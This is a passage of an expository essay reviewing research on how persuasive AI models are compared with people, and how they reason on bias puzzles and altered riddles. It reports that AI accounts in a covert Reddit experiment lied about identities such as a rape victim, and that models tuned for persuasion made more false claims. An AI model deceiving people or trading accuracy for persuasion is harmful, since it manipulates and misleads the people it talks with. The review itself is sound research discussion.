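Signing a petition under one's own name is another small but real commitment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI Security Institute and several universities, models talked to 14,779 British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The models tried to get people to sign petitions without revealing that purpose. Those who agreed entered their name and email address on a petition site. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

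The petition study had no human persuaders, so it can't show that AI is better than people at winning signatures. It is relevant to the contest mainly because it suggests that attitude scores are a poor guide to what people will do. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Providing information about the issue, as the models did against the debaters, was the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

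These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be quite strong. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to explain. It is more informative that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who has opposed factory farming for years needs a prompt to act rather than an argument. A persuader could be excellent at changing opinions and mediocre at prompting action, or the reverse, which is why the donation experiment is a valuable addition to the three on attitudes.

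Linch treats the laboratory results as only part of the evidence, and also counts relationship-building, attracting attention and shaping mass opinion as persuasion. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, largely because its visible effects on the world still seem small. That estimate covers many more abilities than a 14-minute typed conversation tests, so it is consistent with AI winning in such conversations.

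### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back to answer the same questions. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments and about five since those in the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

By the follow-up, AI had kept about 15% of its original persuasive effect and human persuaders about 5%, and the gap between them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The people targeted for persuasion in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and people who return to a survey months later may differ from those who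 don't, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Some effects of conversation with AI last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. Two months is a shorter test than ten, but the subject may matter too. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy was fake can remember that, while people keep hearing new arguments about the pension age in the news.

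The decline also matters less when people decide soon after the conversation, as they would if it took place the evening before a vote. And people can talk to a chatbot every day, while each persuadee in the contest discussed an issue only briefly. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, strengthen it or make people tired of being persuaded.

### Why earlier comparisons looked like a draw

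A year before the contest, the combined evidence showed no advantage for either models or people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. At 0.02, a random message from a model is more persuasive than a random message from a person about 50.6% of the time.

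If scores had a standard deviation of 25, AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters would be an effect size (g) of about 0.18, and its lead over laypeople would be about 0.33. Both are outside the interval in the meta-analysis, so the later contest seems to have measured something different. The 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled certainly differed from that contest. Seven used a single written message with no conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The outcomes ranged from support for a policy to whether a reader thought a message was effective.

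The obvious explanation is that older models wrote static messages and newer ones hold conversations. Hölbling and colleagues found some support for the role of conversation. When they accounted for model, topic and format together, interactive conversations favoured AI more than single messages did. But they fitted six coefficients to 12 results, which makes it easy to find spurious patterns, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. The three comparisons that used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 showed no sign of a larger AI advantage. The meta-analysis provides better evidence that results vary with the set-up than it does for any explanation of why.

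*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies in the pool, tested the model in live debates. Each of 900 participants argued a randomly assigned side of a topic such as school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them.

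The often-repeated figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time comes from this result, since odds 81% higher mean 1.81 to 1, and 1.81/2.81 is 64.4%. The figure leaves out ties, which are likely to be common when people rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Without the personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 77% increase, so it may have been no better than a human opponent.

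This study can't establish that personal data make AI more persuasive, though many readers took it as proof. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, but this came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give the correct p-value as 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than people.

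Another study in the pool, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid human persuaders for success, as the 2026 contest later did. Philipp Schoenegger was the lead author of its first version. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned more for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

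Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer that a person argued for 59.9% of the time. If they had ignored the persuader, they would have chosen that answer about half the time, so Claude's influence was roughly 17 points and the human persuaders' was roughly 10. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%.

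A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it was better at misleading quiz takers. This result is less certain because Liu and colleagues compared the model with human persuaders from the earlier experiment instead of recruiting new ones. Even so, not every model of the time could clearly persuade better than paid people.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their agreement with Claude on later questions fell from 73% to 60%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may be especially quick to stop trusting a source that is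 very confident and wrong, and they would have more chances to notice such errors in a long relationship with a chatbot. They had few such chances in the 2026 contest, because each conversation dealt with a single issue that had no correct answer to reveal.

Formal debates produce even closer results. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Llama 3.1 was an older model by then. Debate judges also decide who argued better, which they can do without changing their own minds.

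### Percentiles on Reddit

Most of these experiments paid people to take part, and paid participants may be more attentive than people usually are online. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. This gives researchers a record of thousands of real attempts at persuasion, and two groups have used the forum to rank models against its users.

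The first was a team at the University of Zurich, which secretly posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025. Its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports results for three versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

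| Writer of the comment | Share that won a delta | Rank among active users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human users | 3% | – | – |

Active users were those with at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the experts had also won at least 30 deltas before then. Personal details made almost no difference, consistent with the corrected result from the GPT-4 debates. The AI ranked at the 98th percentile, but five out of six of its comments did not win a delta.

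These ranks are hard to interpret for several reasons. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that were later deleted. For each post the system wrote 16 candidate comments, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. According to the abstract, the two most successful versions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, although Linch attributes the result to GPT-4o.

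Linch recounts that the AI accounts also lied in some comments, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented personal history can be very persuasive to someone who believes it, and most honest users had nothing comparable to offer. The lies make the experiment an unfair test of argument but a realistic estimate of what a dishonest operator could achieve, and Linch finds it more informative for that reason.

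The experiment was useful but not acceptable, because the people whose beliefs the team tried to change had not agreed to take part in research. Some of them replied to what they thought was a stranger's account of abuse. The forum's moderators said in a statement in the AI Incident Database that nobody had asked them beforehand and that they would have refused. A Reddit executive called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

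Retraction Watch reported that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes that the team did not adopt, and that the study's leader later received a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The figures in the table therefore come from a short abstract written while the experiment was still running, and there is no full paper to check them against.

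OpenAI had already shown that researchers could use r/ChangeMyView without deceiving anyone. Its models wrote replies to posts like those on the forum, and contractors rated them alongside human replies. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* notes that the moderators pointed to this test as the more ethical method. According to Linch, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile.

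On a bell curve, the 78th percentile is about 0.8 standard deviations above average and the 98th about 2.1, so the two results are more than one standard deviation apart, but they measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments about someone else's opinion, while the Reddit posters decided whether to give up their own opinions after reading a reply that was the best of 16 drafts and sometimes included a false life story. The 78th percentile is probably the fairer estimate of how well GPT-4o argued honestly in 2024. People who debate online in their free time are also likely to argue better than the median adult, so even that rank would put the model above most people.

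## Why models win arguments: speed, volume and accuracy

Someone can win an argument by reasoning better or by saying more in the time available. In the 2026 contest, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and as slowly as a debater.

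### The AI at human speed

The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but models that are told to write a certain number of words often overshoot or undershoot. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This adjustment matched the debaters' average length, but not the length of each message.

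Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. AI's advantage over the best human persuaders therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in a short time. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. Length is the more likely cause, because a shorter wait doesn't give the listener any new arguments.

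The slowed AI was about twice as persuasive as random laypeople. It matched the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points relative to the control group. Laypeople moved opinions by only 4.7 points in the pooled estimate from the three attitude experiments.

The laypeople took part in the first experiment and the slowed AI in the second, but both experiments used the same issues and platform, and the gap between the two groups is too large to be chance. The researchers matched the AI's pace to the debaters', so if laypeople wrote even less, part of the AI's lead over them could still come from volume. But typing speed can't easily explain why a model limited to about 51 words at a time did as well as debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major debating championships and had spent about 16 paid hours researching the issues.

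### What the longer messages contained

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the extra words helped because they contained more facts. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. This includes statements about what the monarchy costs, but not opinions such as that monarchy is unfair. Software extracted the claims and checked them by searching the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed.

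Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The pattern was about as strong among the human groups alone. But these are averages for a handful of groups, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations. The groups also differed in training and motivation, so the correlation doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

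The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with roughly the same gain in persuasion. When the AI went from 12 claims to 37, persuasion rose by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Ten extra claims should therefore add much more after the first five than after the first thirty.

The coached debaters don't fit this pattern well. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made 12 claims in slightly shorter messages and was no more persuasive. Each claim the debaters made was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or connected them better to what the listener had said. In a statistical comparison of individual conversations, people were also 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval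 from −0.1 to 3.0 just includes zero.

Ratings from the people being persuaded support the idea that information matters. When the researchers slowed the AI, people rated its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned from it fell by about the same amount. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

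UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar difference in volume. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, and it gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

Liu and colleagues analysed the persuaders' language in their quiz experiment and suggested a different explanation, that Claude won because it expressed more conviction than people did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this idea in the contest and did not find that conviction explained AI's lead. Both results could be right, because a quiz question with two possible answers leaves less room to present many facts, and confidence may matter more.

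### What makes a model more persuasive

The contest's fact-based strategy came from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The experiments covered 707 political positions, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

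In each conversation, the model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Using facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some well-regarded strategies did worse than this basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out a listener's experiences.

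The researchers also changed the models themselves. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in persuasion and in the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after pre-training | +3.5 | −12.5 |
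| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 | – |
| Ten times more computing in pre-training | +1.6 | – |

A model's persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on habits it acquires late in training, so better reasoning may not be the main reason models win arguments. Two versions of one model differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. Larger models did persuade better when the researchers gave them all the same later training, but larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, though both were probably much larger. Size is only a rough guide to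 reasoning ability, so these comparisons don't rule out a role for reasoning.

One such habit is giving a lot of information. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of that relationship is very uncertain. The result from the contest's slowed AI is more convincing evidence, because the researchers deliberately reduced how much the model could say and it became less persuasive.

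### More facts, and more false ones

Across the *Science* experiments, the fact-checking model rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed the prompt to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The prompt to use facts therefore gave listeners at least 15 true claims instead of at most 8, but also more than 9 false ones instead of about 2.

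Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. Even if nobody told the model to lie, 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. This fits the finding that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up didn't make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

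In the contest, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, with an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89. If listeners had been discounting false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy, which had a correlation of only 0.05 with their reactions. A false claim apparently persuaded them about as much as a true one, so carelessness did little to make a persuader less convincing.

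Models can still be both persuasive and accurate. The table shows that training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A developer that cares about accuracy can probably get a persuasive model that is fairly reliable, but not by rewarding persuasion alone.

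### Listeners who don't argue back

Models may also win arguments because people respond differently to an AI than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

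Tomaino, who studies marketing at the University of Florida, thinks people argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind. In pilot studies, participants said an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief and makes them harder to persuade than people who only listen.

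Three further experiments support the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when participants were trying to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. The same model wrote the replies under both labels, so better arguments can't explain the difference.

This effect could have influenced the contest, even though the researchers never told persuadees who their partner was. Nobody can type 294 words in under a second, so many persuadees must have guessed that they were talking to an AI. Slowing the AI raised ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points, and people may then have argued with it more. If so, that extra arguing, rather than the missing facts, caused part of the drop in its persuasiveness. The large fall in ratings of its arguments suggests that the missing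 facts mattered too.

People may also be less passive about issues they care about more than exercise. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people realised they were talking to an AI. A reluctance to argue with machines probably adds to their advantage in some conversations, but it can't fully explain it.

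### Arguments that sound good and arguments that hold up

An argument can change people's attitudes without being sound. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to measure persuasiveness and logic separately. They recruited 13 computer science students at the University of Liverpool to debate government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The other debaters were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups: the model alone, several copies dividing the work, and several copies dividing the work that could also look up arguments in a database.

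The debates followed formal rules. Software classified each sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking for a reason or giving one, and recorded what each side was committed to. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The researchers used the results of 192 debates to rank the 22 debaters by logical persuasiveness. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, which produced a second ranking.

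Readers ranked the nine model set-ups in the top nine places. In the logical ranking, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. That student ranked 15th with readers, while the readers' favourite, a set-up using several copies of GPT-4o and the database, ranked 13th on logic. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people rate the models more highly than their reasoning deserves because they are polished and fluent.

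The logical ranking is more favourable to the models than that conclusion suggests. The lowest-ranked model set-up came 14th, ahead of eight of the 13 students. Every set-up therefore ranked above most of the students on logic as well as on felt persuasiveness, although the best students could beat the models.

Neither ranking is very solid. The debates covered only one topic, and some of the students said they weren't familiar with the difference between the left-wing and right-wing positions they had to argue. Only 36 debates were between a student and a model, and Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

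The debaters also decided for themselves when they had lost, which is a more basic problem. A model that readily admits a good point would lose more often than a stubborn one with worse arguments, even though conceding is often more intelligent. Models trained to be agreeable may be especially likely to concede. The study is good evidence that readers' impressions and success under formal rules can differ, but weaker evidence that models reason badly.

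### Quick recall or quick typing

On one view, a model's command of facts is part of its intelligence. We admire a barrister who can produce the right precedent without notes, and exams have time limits partly because speed matters. A model also has to pick out the facts that bear on the listener's objection from everything it has learned. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without writing more, so typing speed alone doesn't explain how many facts it supplied.

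On the other view, the contest measured an advantage that people would also have if they could write faster. The debaters wrote about 34 words per minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. Their tie with the slowed AI suggests that they used a limited number of words at least as well as it did. If the rules had let them paste in prepared answers, they might have closed some of the remaining gap without becoming any more intelligent.

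The second view seems largely right about the champions, and the first about ordinary people. Laypeople were about half as persuasive as an AI that wrote at a debater's pace, so writing faster would probably not be enough for them to match it. They would also need to know more about topics such as pensions or the monarchy, and to see which facts answered the other person's point.

Spoken conversation would be a useful test because it should remove most of a model's advantage in volume without reducing its knowledge. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, and a model can't go much faster without becoming hard to follow.

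Even a fair win on facts may not serve the listener well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that process. Fact-checkable claims look like persuasion. But 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to read the messages and reply in that time. Few people could check even a handful before giving their opinion.

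## Reasoning through everyday and unfamiliar questions

Psychologists have tested ordinary people's reasoning for decades, and people get many of the questions wrong. Current models usually do better, but a small change in wording can make them fail a question that most people find easy.

### What ordinary adults can do

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests people aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills. They are much closer to "most people" than the students and paid volunteers in most experiments. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, their average scores on scales from 0 to 500 were 260 in literacy, 263 in numeracy and 251 in adaptive problem solving, which covers problems whose conditions may change along the way.

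The median adult is at Level 2 in literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. In literacy, adults at this level can follow a text of several paragraphs with some distracting information and draw simple inferences from it. Adults at Level 4 can handle long, dense documents, such as some tenancy agreements, in which the answer to a question depends on conditions scattered over several pages. About 12% of adults reach Level 4 or higher in literacy, 14% in numeracy and 5% in adaptive problem solving. In literacy, 26% are at or below Level 1 and can at most find clearly signposted information in fairly short texts.

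A system that only just reached Level 4 in literacy would therefore outscore about 88% of adults. In OECD's *Is education losing the race with technology*, experts judged that AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, could already outperform 90% of adults on the literacy test and between 57% and 88% on the numeracy test, and they expected it to solve both tests completely by 2026. These figures are based on experts' judgements about the questions, not on AI test scores. But models have improved so much since then that it would be surprising if the median adult still read a contract more accurately than a current model.

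The choice of comparison group matters here too, since adults with tertiary education scored 33 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, higher in literacy than those who stopped at upper secondary school. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how the world's population would do on test questions by having language models adjust the known scores of particular groups. They found that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in its other abilities. The method is still rough. When they checked it against known results, its estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 on school mathematics and science.

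### Tempting wrong answers

The cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles that have an obvious answer which is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

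x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so x is 0.05, or 5 cents.

Programs can make this mistake too. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a predictor that scores possible lines of reasoning and selects which to pursue. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 sounds sensible, so the predictor may score it highly and drop the alternatives too early. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive errors of this kind had appeared in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Newer models that reason step by step also seem less prone to them, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). However, the bat-and-ball problem is so famous that a model could have memorized the answer.

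Syllogisms test whether someone can separate logic from belief. All flowers need water and roses need water, but it does not follow that roses are flowers. The argument is easy to accept anyway because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this effect belief bias, and experiments have found it in people since the 1980s. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in most of the models it tested, which did better when the logically correct answer was also believable. This is a serious weakness in a conversation partner, because people most need help with an argument when they already like its conclusion.

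People also tend to give too little weight to base rates. In a classic problem, a short description makes someone sound like an engineer. The person comes from a group of engineers and lawyers, so the probability that they are an engineer also depends on the proportion of engineers in the group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that people given a base-rate problem estimated an average probability of 52% when the base rate was 30%, and 68% when it was 70%.

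Bayes' rule shows how far apart those answers should have been:

odds after the description = odds before it × strength of the description

A base rate of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. An answer of 52% means odds of about 1.09, so the description must have multiplied the odds by about 2.5. With a base rate of 70%, the odds start at 2.33 and should rise to about 5.9, which is a probability of 86%. People's average answer was 18 points lower. They took the base rate into account, but not nearly enough.

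Older models did no better. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did. Both people and models improve when the question uses counts, such as 30 people out of 100, instead of probabilities. People can also do well when they know the subject. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), a study on gender and jobs, people combined the evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted their answers in the right direction but gave extreme ones, because they treated "nurses don't perform surgery" as a rule.

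### The Linda problem

A puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much models have improved and how much they may rely on memory. In the puzzle, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and went to anti-nuclear demonstrations. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models with the usual question of whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

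The second answer is tempting because the description fits a feminist much better than it fits a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 50 of them are bank tellers. Even if 45 of those 50 are feminists, there are still fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

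In a comparison cited by *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), people broke this rule in 58.5% of their judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. Later models did better still when *OptimismBench* (2026) tested the rule with 50 items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

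Some of the human errors may come from how people interpret the wording rather than from faulty logic. In ordinary conversation, someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may take the first to mean she isn't a feminist. This is a sensible reading if the speaker is choosing words carefully, but it leads to a wrong answer on a probability test.

The models may also succeed partly because they have seen the Linda problem before, since it appears in many textbooks. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave an AI decision model called Jev the original question and an edited version with the same structure, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version wrongly all 500 times. It was confident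 in both cases, giving the right answer a probability of around 90% in the original and less than 3% in the edited version.

This result is dramatic, but the test covered only one question and one system. Repeating the question 500 times shows only that Jev answers it consistently. The 50 items in *OptimismBench* are better evidence about leading models, and they suggest that the best ones apply the rule quite generally. But these models evidently haven't mastered probability in general. *OptimismBench* also tested a less famous rule, that the estimated probability of an effect should not move in the wrong direction as the dose of its cause increases. All five models broke it in 28% to 33% of cases, including the three that never broke the Linda rule. Without human scores for this second rule, we can't tell whether people would do better.

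### Soup, stoves and wagons

Few conversations involve probability puzzles. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested more ordinary reasoning, about what happens when someone bumps a glass or turns around. Participants read a short scenario with a blank and chose the more likely of two ways to fill it, so guessing would score 50%. The 142 people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, did about as well as the people.

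People and models often got the same questions wrong. Told that Ali turns on the stove, both usually say that soup on the stove gets warmer, but they often miss that soup on the table gets colder. When Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people retry some of the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even defended them, so they weren't just being careless.

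Most people fail the soup problem after a one-word change. Critics often cite such failures as proof that models only match patterns and don't really reason, but by that standard the same is true of most people on this problem. The researchers also disturbed different parts of some of the models' networks. The parts that respond to specific content, such as stoves or soup, did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than the parts that represent a problem's abstract structure. The researchers couldn't run this test on the human participants, so the conclusion that people also rely heavily on pattern matching depends on how similar their mistakes are to the models'. That similarity is still a good reason not to treat pattern matching as the opposite of ordinary human reasoning.

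### Riddles without a trick

Other tests use questions that people and models get wrong in different ways. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, became known in 2024 because ordinary people beat the leading models on it. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by taking 30 riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick.

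In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because his horse is called Friday. In an altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. If a model's answer still involves a horse called Monday, the model has followed the original riddle instead of answering the altered one.

The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. The table shows the share of correct answers.

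| | Real riddles | Riddles without a trick | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |

The two groups score almost the same overall, but on each type of question one group or the other leads by about 30 points.

Memorisation explains part of the models' lead on the real riddles. When Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, and less likely to solve the altered version of it. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they could not do the same for the models.

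The models' failures are real, but the test exaggerates them in two ways. The researchers did not use the models' extended reasoning modes, so the test measured something like a first reaction. And a question that ends with "How is this possible?" normally implies that there is something to explain. People mostly coped with that wording, though, so it can't fully explain the models' failures. The models also varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the altered questions literally in the large majority of cases and scored 91% overall, well above people. The average model's tendency to treat plain questions as tricks is therefore not inevitable in a language model.

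The altered riddles may matter more than the originals to someone asking a chatbot for advice, because people's problems often resemble a famous problem but differ in one important detail. A tenant's dispute may look like a thousand others online except for one unusual clause in the lease, and good advice depends on noticing that clause.

### Games with no instructions

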